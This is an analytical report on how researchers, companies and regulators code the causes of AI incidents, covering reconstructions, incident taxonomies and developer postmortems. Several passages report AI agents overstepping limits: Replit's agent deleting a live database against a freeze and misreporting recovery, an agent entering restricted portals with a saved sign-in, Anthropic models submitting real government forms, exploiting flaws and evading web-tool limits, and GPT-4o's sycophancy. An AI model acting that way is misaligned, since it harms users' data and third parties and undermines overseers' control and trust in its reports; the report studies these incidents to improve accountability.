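One case is based on reports that an OpenAI agent had accessed Australian government health portals. Five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the suspected hazard present, and in none of 30 sessions without it. This comparison is a but-for test, which checks whether the failure would have happened without the hazard. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on the original system.

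The researchers built 108 reconstructions, 106 of them with at least one comparison version, and report that they reproduced the harm in 89 percent. That figure is generous because it counts a single harmful session as a reproduction and includes results from older models and from simulations revised after a first failure. In the main runs, 32 reconstructions showed a statistically significant effect, and another 23 showed harm but not a significant effect.

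Even a clear effect shows only that the hazard can cause the harm in the models tested. The original agent may have run on a different model or failed for another reason. Still, the results suggest that investigators of similar incidents should examine the agent's surroundings and task before its training. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models explained 2 percent, although less similar models might differ more.

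Twelve of the reconstructions never produced the harm. In seven of those, the public report described the damaging command but included little of the preceding conversation and tool outputs, so the researchers had to guess at them. Companies could supply these details if they kept them. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting a scheme that would require participants to disclose certain agent failures and preserve detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

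## Coding design choices and human factors

Public reports of AI failures seldom include a system prompt or a log, but they often describe the people involved. A reader may learn what a worker wanted from the system, whether anyone checked its output and whether anyone could stop the system. Three research teams have used such details to code causes that lie partly outside the model. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim. It attributes about 83 percent of workplace AI incidents to systems that didn't behave as workers would have wanted, and 74 percent of those mismatches to developers.

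### From an incident to a misaligned trait

The researchers began with the 1,256 incidents in the AIID as of November 2025. A language model, GPT-5, read each one and kept 286 in which a worker or organisation used AI to do, support or manage a job task. Its instructions excluded malicious use and cases that affected only customers or the public.

To find out what workers want, the researchers used a survey from *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It covers 171 computer-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. For these tasks, 202 workers who knew them well and 197 developers rated, on a five-point scale, where an AI system that helps should fall between twelve pairs of opposite traits. One item, for example, asks whether it should be imaginative and bring new ideas or stay practical and follow familiar approaches.

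The researchers then used the language model to search the 286 incidents for the surveyed tasks, and it found at least one in 214 of them. They count each appearance of a task in an incident as a "task occurrence", so an incident in which a lawyer uses a chatbot both to research a case and to draft the filing counts as two. The 214 incidents contained 482 task occurrences.

Finally, the model answered two questions about each trait in each task occurrence. In one incident, a South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which supplied non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. The questions for one of the traits were roughly these:

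1. Was the AI imaginative when the worker needed it to be practical?
2. Would the incident still have occurred if the AI had not been imaginative?

The researchers treated the trait as a cause if the answer to the first question was yes, the answer to the second was no, and the surveyed workers had also preferred a practical system for that task. The second question is a but-for test, which a language model answered using only the news coverage.

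Two researchers checked each step on 100 incidents.

| Step | What remained | Kappa between the two researchers | Kappa between the model and the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen at work? | 286 incidents | 0.79 | 0.66, then 0.85 with a revised prompt |
| Which surveyed tasks did it involve? | 214 incidents, 482 task occurrences | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 with a revised prompt |
| Did a misaligned trait cause it? | 179 incidents, 378 task occurrences | 0.87 | 0.90 |

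These figures are high, but the researchers tested each revised prompt on the same 100 incidents whose errors had guided the revision. For tasks and traits, they also judged the model's answers instead of coding the incidents themselves.

### What the two percentages measure

The 83 percent figure represents 179 of the 214 incidents with a surveyed task. Those 179 are 63 percent of all 286 workplace incidents. Nobody tested the 72 incidents without a surveyed task for misaligned traits, so the true share under the researchers' test could be anywhere from 63 to 88 percent.

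The matching step probably raised the figure too. The model kept a task only if the use of AI in it "was the main source of the incident", so most incidents in which another cause mattered more were excluded before the question about traits.

An incident also counts as misaligned if the model flags just one trait in one task. The model can flag up to twelve traits per task, one for each pair. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, independently of the others, it would find a misalignment in up to 46 percent of the single-task incidents that had none. It flagged two or more traits in 145 of the 214 incidents, and ten in one of them.

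The 74 percent is a share of the 378 misaligned task occurrences, so an incident with five misaligned tasks counts five times. It also doesn't quite match the paper's own counts of 293 occurrences attributed to developers and 85 to other causes, which give 77.5 percent.

### Would a different trait have prevented the incident?

The most common mismatch, in 58.8 percent of the misaligned occurrences, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. The survey defines basic as fast and simple even if less perfect, and precise as highly skilled. These definitions nearly determine the answer to the but-for question, because when an AI system makes a mistake at work, a more skilled system would probably have avoided it, whatever the cause.

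Other results suggest the same problem. The model found no incidents in which a system was too warm, too easy to understand or too open to challenge. For several of the pairs, most people would call one trait better, so the finding that incidents involve the worse one provides little information about design.

In the legal sector, the most common complaint was that a system was imaginative when lawyers wanted a practical one (33 task occurrences). In human resources, it was that a system was fast when staff wanted an explainable one (11). Since 2022, incidents with imaginative systems have become more common and those with fast systems less common, which fits the spread of generative AI.

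News stories seldom establish whether a harm would have happened without a particular design choice. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues discuss the software that Amazon used to dismiss delivery drivers in its Flex programme, which penalised drivers for delays due to traffic or bad weather. They classify the software as fast when human resources staff needed explanations. But it could have explained that a driver was late three times and still dismissed him. The dismissals might have stopped if the software had taken traffic into account, or if a manager had reviewed each case and had time to overrule the software. Press coverage can't show which of these changes would have been enough.

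A trait such as "too imaginative" also describes behaviour, which could arise without any engineer at Legal Genius choosing it. The tool may have lacked a way to look up real judgments, its training may have rewarded plausible text, or nobody may have added a check that each cited case exists. Each of these faults would receive the same trait code.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as a controlled experiment would, and that other factors may have contributed to the same incidents. They also note that the AIID over-represents newsworthy harms and American ones, and that a list of tasks leaves out much of a job, such as workers' skills and how well a product fits the organisation. A useful further check would be to ask the model the same questions about old incidents whose causes later became public, giving it only the early news reports.

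### Developers who did not build the systems

To decide whether developers were responsible for a failure, the researchers compared workers' and developers' survey answers. They attributed an imaginative system's failure at a task to its developers if workers wanted a practical system for that task and developers favoured an imaginative one. If both groups wanted a practical system, the researchers attributed the failure to other causes. The share attributed to developers was 79 percent in human resources and 44 percent in customer service.

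The surveyed developers had no known connection with the systems that failed. Ranjit and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and each rated ten tasks. To qualify, they had to use AI at least weekly, work in coding, technical writing or systems administration, and have a main role in engineering or research. They did not need to have built an AI product. The survey also excluded managers, who often decide how much speed matters and how many staff will check the results. At Amazon, an engineer told a reporter that the company thought the Flex programme's benefits far outweighed its "collateral damage". That sounds more like a company setting priorities than a programmer misunderstanding what staff need.

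The ratings are also noisy. The researchers count a gap of more than half a point between workers and developers as a disagreement, but two developers who rated the same item typically differed by about 1.3 points. The average task had ratings from eleven or twelve developers, which reduces some of this noise. Some tasks had as few as three, so a half-point gap on those could easily result from which developers happened to answer.

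If differences between developers and workers led to incidents, the largest differences should appear often in the incident record. Ranjit and colleagues found the clearest difference over politeness, with developers favouring polite systems and workers wanting straightforward ones. Yet excessive politeness accounts for only 0.4 percent of the misaligned occurrences. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggest that such failures may not be newsworthy or may take a long time to surface. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make the incident record a poor test of the theory. The 74 percent is best read as a measure of how often developers in general would have chosen differently from workers, not of how often a developer's choice led to harm.

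### Failures in the use of generative AI

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* codes a wider range of causes and makes a weaker claim about them. Its researchers read 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository and sorted what went wrong into 14 "sociotechnical failure modes", a term that covers people and institutions as well as technology. They grouped the modes by the stage at which each arises.

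| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or stating false information as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | A use that the developer failed to anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

"Design" here unusually covers the collection and quality of training data and the resources a model consumes, so it includes some training artefacts but few decisions about how a product's parts fit together. The use stage also includes 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI-generated art as human work, and 23 cases of "improper use", in which someone relied on AI for professional work without properly reviewing the output.

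Two of the researchers coded a tenth of the incidents together for practice, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They don't report a kappa score. When a report didn't establish that harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. They call their analysis of failures and harms "strictly correlative" because the reports generally don't allow them to infer causes.

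Coders recorded use as a failure mode in 60 percent of incidents, partly because of the coding rule. They could record several failure modes, but they looked for the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". Use comes last in the chain of causes before an event, so the nearest cause will often be something a person did with the system. The counts for the separate modes add up to about 1.1 codes per incident, compared with 3.78 failure causes under GMF, whose coders looked for technical faults earlier in the chain.

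The choice of code matters most for malicious use. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind fake sexual images, it was built on an open-source model. They argue that current law allows people to develop products specifically for such abuse. The code "malicious use" omits the developer's decision to build such a product, which is arguably an easier cause for a regulator to remove.

### Breakdowns between agents and people

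Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead ask what a person could know, stop or undo when an AI agent went wrong. From 3,754 AIID and AIAAIC records, they retrieved 979 by searching for the names of agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and cases without a real failure between an agent and people, they had 695. They also checked 280 of the records the search had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, though all 23 fitted the existing categories.

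The definition of agents is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots, which serve as a baseline. An incident has low autonomy if a person took part in each of the system's contributions (453 incidents), and high autonomy if the system acted on its own between points of contact (242). An incident can have more than one failure mode.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
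| **During the interaction** | | |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
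| Intervention or handoff to a human fails | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| Behaviour drifts from its intended role | 56 | 13 |
| Delegated authority extends too far | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

Two coders labelled 139 of the incidents independently, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 for the twelve modes and 0.95 for autonomy. They could agree this closely partly because the modes stay close to what a victim or journalist can observe. For example, a coder can tell that an intervention failed without seeing the agent's logs. When an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a Meta employee's emails, she sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect and she had to run to her computer to end the process.

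Most of these modes explain why an error reached someone, not why the system made it. GMF's technical labels leave out this step between the system's behaviour and the harm. The modes can still suggest repairs. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. A version that could only report prices could not have spent his money, whatever made the model misjudge the request.

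Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the deployment configuration often shapes a failure more than the model's competence does. They say the same model on the same task fails differently under different configurations. That is probably true, but their 695 incidents can't establish it, because they involve different products doing different jobs. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so some of the contrast may be between older and newer systems. The researchers acknowledge this and propose tests that vary the configuration while holding the model and task fixed. The approval experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues came close to such a test, and its results support the argument.

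### One incident under several schemes

Different schemes can give the same event quite different codes. The table shows how each scheme applies to a false court citation such as the one in the South African filing. The codes in the last row follow from the published definitions.

| Scheme | Code | Where the fault appears to lie |
|---|---|---|
| *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* | Hallucination | The model |
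| The same scheme, as a second code | Improper use | The lawyer who didn't check |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Imaginative where the worker wanted practical | The product's design |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Unclear provenance; failure goes undetected | An interface that didn't show which cases were real |

The model, the user and the interface can all contribute to the same failure. *A Closer Look* treats the model's invention of cases and the lawyer's failure to check them as both necessary for the harm, and a link from each citation to the judgment might also have prevented it. But a researcher who counts causes under only one scheme will find that the problem lies mainly with models, users or interfaces, depending on the scheme. The remedies differ too. *A Closer Look* recommends teaching the public what AI can and can't do, citing examples such as a Canadian lawyer who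 said she hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. A tool that blocked any citation it couldn't find would protect her clients even without that teaching.

Three teams have coded another incident, and readers can compare their codes with its only source. In 2018 an Australian telecommunications company introduced a bot to handle every fault on its network. The bot could fix a fault remotely, send a technician or pass the case to a human operator, and it sent far too many technicians. MIT's language model labelled the case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 194*, with AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Wang, Zhu and colleagues code the incident as a failed intervention, because staff tried to stop the bot and couldn't. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues identify design choices that favoured final, simplified decisions where engineers needed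 flexibility.

The database has one report on the incident, AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), whose author says he saw the failure up close. He insists that the technology was not at fault and blames careless design, thin testing and the lack of an off switch. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues join two phrases from his article, which makes it seem that the team couldn't turn off the bot in cases that only a human could understand. The article describes two separate problems. The bot misjudged some faults that a human operator would have understood, and the team couldn't turn it off because every fault passed through it and the company had already let go of the staff who used to handle them. Even if the bot had been more open to challenge, the company would have had too few people to challenge it. None of the three codes records the decision to let those people go.

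## Causes established from inside the organisation

Companies sometimes publish inside accounts of failures, as did the man who wrote about the Australian telecommunications bot. A *postmortem* is an investigation of a failure, written by the organisation that built or ran the system. Its writers can use logs, prompts and training records that journalists never see. For three well-known failures in 2025 and one in 2026, readers can compare what the developer disclosed with what outsiders already knew.

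### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin posted screenshots throughout, including one where the agent wrote that it had panicked.

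An outside coder could reasonably infer that Replit had built the product without a barrier between the agent and customers' live data. The agent deleted live data, so it must have had permission to do so. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Nobody approved the command before it ran.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed this on X within days. He wrote that the deletion should never have been possible, and that Replit had started giving applications separate databases for development and live use. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything, and an easier way to restore a backup.

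These remedies don't explain why the agent ran the command. The only explanation came from the agent, which had also been wrong about the backup. Someone at Replit with the full log could look at what the agent had read just before the deletion, then rerun the session from that point with and without that material. Masad promised a postmortem, but his posts dealt mainly with fixes.

"Design choice" still fits, although permissions normally belong to deployment configuration. If Replit had offered separate databases and Lemkin had left the option off, the fault would have been in his settings. Masad's announcement implies that customers didn't have this protection by default, so Replit had to change the product. The agent's failure to follow an instruction was a second cause, since an agent that followed it would have left the database alone. But separate databases protect live data whichever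 model Replit uses, so the design is the more useful cause to record.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained about its flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

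Outsiders could tell that the update was responsible, because ChatGPT's behaviour changed for many people at once, but not which part of it. An update can change the model, the system prompt or both, and the public clues pointed to the prompt. Users who extracted ChatGPT's prompt found an instruction to match the user's "vibe" in an older version and an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery in a version from the end of April. A coder with only those two texts might well have chosen deployment configuration as the cause.

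OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to training. The company trains each update partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The first effective remedy was a change to the prompt rather than to training. OpenAI made it after the update, late on Sunday 27 April, to reduce the harm until it could restore the previous model.

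The postmortem also describes decisions that outsiders could not have seen. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the users' response.

This was OpenAI's second explanation in a few days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In that post OpenAI also promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts, so even the remedies didn't show which category the cause belonged in. In *2nd May 2025*, an entry on his software blog, Willison (2025) recalled criticising the first post as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. A coder who labelled the incident from the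 first post alone would have missed most of the evidence.

OpenAI has good evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery, because restoring the earlier model gave users more balanced answers. It has much weaker evidence about the individual changes. To learn which ones were necessary, the company would have to train versions of the update that each leave out one change, such as the feedback signal, the memory changes or the fresher data. OpenAI reports no such tests, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment".

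"Training artefact" is the right category for the flattery, whichever change contributed most. But people also chose the reward signals and decided to launch, and a record with only that code would not show that a sycophancy test was missing. OpenAI said it was adding such a test, which could catch the same fault in later models even if something different in training caused it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

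On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies to users. Outsiders coding the incident had screenshots of the posts and, unusually, a published system prompt. xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts in May, after the bot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Shortly before the July posts, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July. An outsider could have coded the cause as "deployment configuration" that evening with some confidence.

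Musk gave a different explanation the next day, writing that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. That sounds like a tendency the model could have acquired in training. In a longer statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI said outdated instructions in that code had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The instructions included reflecting a post's tone and not being afraid of offending people who were politically correct.

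The line that outsiders had noticed in the published prompt was not among the instructions xAI listed. Someone coding the incident from outside would therefore have chosen the right category but perhaps the wrong instruction. If xAI had deleted only the published line on that basis, the instructions it listed would have stayed in place.

xAI wrote that it had found the harmful instructions through ablations, which are but-for tests on parts of a system, like deleting the Christmas offer from the furniture retailer's prompt. This is better evidence about a specific component than either Replit or OpenAI offered. However, xAI didn't publish how often Grok produced such posts with and without each instruction, so outsiders can't assess the result.

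xAI also maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Ablations on Grok alone can't establish this. They can show that Grok needed the instructions to behave as it did, but not that another model would have praised Hitler after reading them. xAI could find out by giving several models the same instructions and the same posts. If most of them stayed civil, Grok's training was a cause as well.

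The evidence therefore supports "deployment configuration" as a cause, but it may not be the only one. xAI had also traced the May incident to a change in Grok's instructions. Two such failures within two months suggest that the company's review of these changes was also at fault, and neither ablations nor a corrected prompt would fix that.

### Visa applications from a model under test

The public noticed those three failures before the developers explained them, but outsiders might never have identified the next one. In a 2026 Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*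 (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said the model had sent 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and the official said no systems had been compromised.

The department received twenty incomplete applications through a form that anyone can use. An official who noticed them would have had little reason to suspect an AI model. Without Anthropic's disclosure, there would probably be no event record or cause code.

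Anthropic's brief public account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists four kinds of unwanted behaviour: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This precaution is sensible, but details that could help an attacker may also be needed to code an incident's cause.

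At least three things had to go wrong for the applications to reach the State Department. The practice form didn't load, the test environment let the model reach the live site, and the model treated the real form as an acceptable substitute. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. That deals with the second cause, but it wouldn't protect a customer who gives a released model a browser and asks it to practise filling in a form, because the model might still treat a real form as an acceptable substitute.

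Anthropic had already named more than one kind of cause for a more serious set of incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. It also identifies two problems in the models, "biased reasoning" (a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real) and "recklessness" (a willingness to do harm in order to complete a task).

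This explains the causes more fully than "misconfiguration" alone, and a similar account would suit the visa applications. But biased reasoning and recklessness, like the cognitive errors in Ezell and colleagues' scheme, describe behaviour without explaining what in the training produced it.

### Causes coded from operational records

Companies rarely explain a failure to the public in this much detail, but each incident in a large online service produces a ticket, a discussion among the engineers on call and often a postmortem. Three teams have coded causes from such records.

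Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal incident database for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that involved services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use GPT models. To study causes, they kept only severe incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis and excluded false alarms. Company policy prevented them from publishing how many remained.

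They sorted the causes into five categories:

- infrastructure, such as worn-out processors and network faults (27.2 percent);
- configuration, such as engineers setting up too few copies of a model (24.5 percent);
- bugs in code (21.5 percent);
- incorrect use by customers (14.1 percent);
- operational errors, such as using expired credentials (12.7 percent).

Two researchers developed the categories on 40 percent of the incidents, checked them on another 20 percent and measured agreement on the rest. They repeated the labelling several times and reported the best round, in which kappa for root causes was 0.93.

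The study gives the example of faulty graphics processors, which can make a model produce gibberish. An outside coder who read users' complaints would probably look for a fault in the model, and GMF has labels that would seem to fit. An engineer inside the organisation, with access to the logs, might find that every bad answer came from the same machine. Chen and colleagues found that the same symptom often had different causes, including hardware, settings, code and the customer's own mistakes.

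They also recorded how each incident ended, and the fix often didn't match the cause. Bugs caused 21.5 percent of incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 percent by changing code. Restoring an earlier version is usually faster, and some services recovered without help. A coder who infers the cause from the first fix will therefore often be wrong. For example, a prompt change reduced GPT-4o's flattery, but the prompt hadn't caused it.

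Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied a Microsoft platform that runs trained models for customers. They assigned one of four causes to each of the platform's 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. About 60 percent were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs customers' requests through it. About 20 percent were infrastructure failures, and the rest were faults in model configuration or in operations.

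Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. To test the labels, the team drew about six incidents from each engineer's share, 31 in total, and had them labelled again. Agreement between the two sets of labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89, which is consistent with only two disagreements. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

These categories are harder to interpret than they look. About 40 percent of the inference engine failures were timeouts, meaning that a request took too long, but a timeout is a symptom that can result from a bug, too little computing capacity or a customer's very long prompt. The rulebook also splits misconfiguration across three of the four headings, putting faulty deployment templates under infrastructure, faulty headers under model configuration and faulty alerts under operations, so the published shares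 don't show how often a wrong setting was to blame. When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in its written summary, so the code could depend on the order in which the summary mentioned them.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool, a language model and the software that coordinates them. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from businesses that supplied anonymised reports. Two researchers coded each incident by the component boundary where the failure began. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

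In one of the business incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model. Nobody updated the part of the system that converts users' questions into embeddings, so the questions' embeddings no longer matched those of the documents. The search tool kept returning documents, but most were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nine days passed before a user's complaint started an investigation.

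An outsider who saw one of those answers would probably have called it a hallucination and blamed the language model. The engineers found a mismatch in the deployment configuration, which retraining the model would not have fixed. Paul and Nandy write that generation failures often begin with poor retrieval in this way, so their division between retrieval failures (25.3 percent) and generation failures (20.7 percent) is less clear than it appears.

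| Study | Incidents | Distribution of causes | Kappa for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services; number withheld | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code 21.5%, customer use 14.1%, operations 12.7% | 0.93, best round |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform | Inference engine about 60%, infrastructure about 20%, others about 20% | 0.89, on 31 incidents |
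| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents in open-source and business systems | Retrieval 25.3%, generation 20.7%, tools 19.3%, orchestration 18.7%, integration 16.0% | 0.84, after reconciliation |

The kappa values come from different procedures, so they don't rank the studies by reliability.

### What operational records leave out

These studies have better evidence about each incident than any coder who works from news reports, but they cover a narrow set of incidents. Two of the three used Microsoft's records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft catches many faults before customers notice, so its incidents may not be typical of those at other providers. Most of Paul and Nandy's open-source cases concern two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and their business cases come from a small number of organisations.

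The records also cover outages more than harm to the public. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 85.5 percent of incidents were slow or failing services and failed deployments. The other 14.5 percent involved bad output, including poor answers and faulty content filters. Public databases select incidents in almost the opposite way. The AIID excludes most outages, so few of Microsoft's incidents would qualify. Chen and colleagues attribute 24.5 percent of incidents to configuration, but a researcher can't apply that figure to the AIID.

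Monitoring explains part of this difference. In the study by Ranganathan and colleagues, about three quarters of the incidents produced the error code for an internal server fault, and automatic monitors detected about the same share. The sofa chatbot's false promise would have produced no error code, because the software worked normally and returned a polite answer within a second or two. GPT-4o's flattery got past monitoring in the same way, and users gave it good scores.

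Paul and Nandy come closest to covering such failures. In 51 percent of the incidents they studied, the system continued to pass its health checks while giving wrong results. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Some silent failures are presumably never noticed, so no study of incident records can include them.

Training artefacts are nearly absent from all three lists of causes. None of Chen and colleagues' five categories covers artefacts such as GPT-4o's flattery. Ranganathan and colleagues mention "invalid weights" under model configuration, though that could simply mean a damaged file. The near-absence isn't evidence that training seldom causes failures, because the engineers who write these tickets run models that other people trained. They can restart a server or restore an old setting, but they can't change what a model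 has learned.

Paul and Nandy introduced another bias by including only incidents with a documented root cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 failures from wrong settings and 100 from training. Wrong settings show up in the log of recent changes, so engineers document the cause of 80 of the settings failures but only 20 of the training failures. A study that required a documented cause would then include 100 incidents and attribute 80 percent of them to wrong settings, when the true share was 50 percent. Chen and colleagues' requirement of a detailed root cause analysis could have the same effect.

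The requirement is still reasonable for anyone who wants to know how particular failures happen, because a guess about the cause wouldn't tell them that. But the requirement makes the percentages a poor guide to how common each cause is.

### Which cause a developer would rather name

A developer that explains its own failure also has a stake in the explanation. The least damaging cause to admit is usually a small, recent mistake that someone has already corrected. xAI's explanation fits this pattern. The company blamed outdated code that had been live for 16 hours and said the model was not at fault. It had launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep Grok 4 from being associated with them. The statement may still be true, but xAI's incentive is a reason to want the ablation results before accepting the claim about the model.

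Replit's explanation, a missing barrier between databases, was convenient in a different way. The flaw was embarrassing, but Replit could add a barrier and advertise it. An agent that disregards direct instructions is a worse problem to admit, because Replit couldn't promise customers a complete fix.

OpenAI volunteered that testers had been uneasy about the update and that it launched it anyway, which it called the wrong decision. People seldom invent facts that make them look careless, so this part of the postmortem deserves more trust than a claim that protects the product. But the admission doesn't make the technical explanation more certain, because a company can be candid about a decision and still be unsure which reward signal caused the problem.

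Candid reports also carry legal risk. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer an account that names a component but leaves out the people who had warned about it. Mandatory reporting rules can change this incentive, depending on what companies must disclose about causes.

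Word choice can also suggest a cause. Anthropic called the visa applications and similar episodes "unintended model actions" with minimal impact. In the statement published by Curi and colleagues, the White House task force on advanced AI called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. "Fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, while "unintended" draws attention away from whether the model knew the site was real. A coder who copied either phrase into a field for intent would adopt one side's view.

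Engineers write internal records to get a service running again, so public relations concerns influence these records less, but they aren't neutral. Chen and colleagues attribute 14.1 percent of incidents to customers who used the service incorrectly. In their example, a customer's badly prepared queries increased the load on the service's processors. One could equally blame the service for letting a single customer do that, and in another case engineers solved a similar problem by limiting how fast a heavy user could send requests. The provider's staff decided which incidents to attribute to customers, and customers had no say in the coding.

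Honest companies can also be wrong about their own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases of unauthorised access, which the company had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

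Involving outsiders thus led to a correction before they had investigated anything. Anthropic's agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information with METR. METR could use that access to check whether the evidence supports "recklessness", or whether the misconfigured test explains more than Anthropic says.

The public has no such access. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs the congressman had requested and hadn't fully answered most of his questions. One of those questions was how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to confine it. The answer would have helped to show whether the incidents Anthropic disclosed were unusual.

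## What reporting rules ask about causes

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report some AI incidents. Companies can ignore these laws less easily than a congressman's questions, so the reports could supply the causes that public databases lack. But the laws cover few incidents, and only the EU asks companies to explain the cause on its forms.

### Which incidents companies must report

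The EU's AI Act creates two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or for deciding who gets essential services, to report to a national authority. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models.

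Both duties depend on a *serious incident*. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, this is an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

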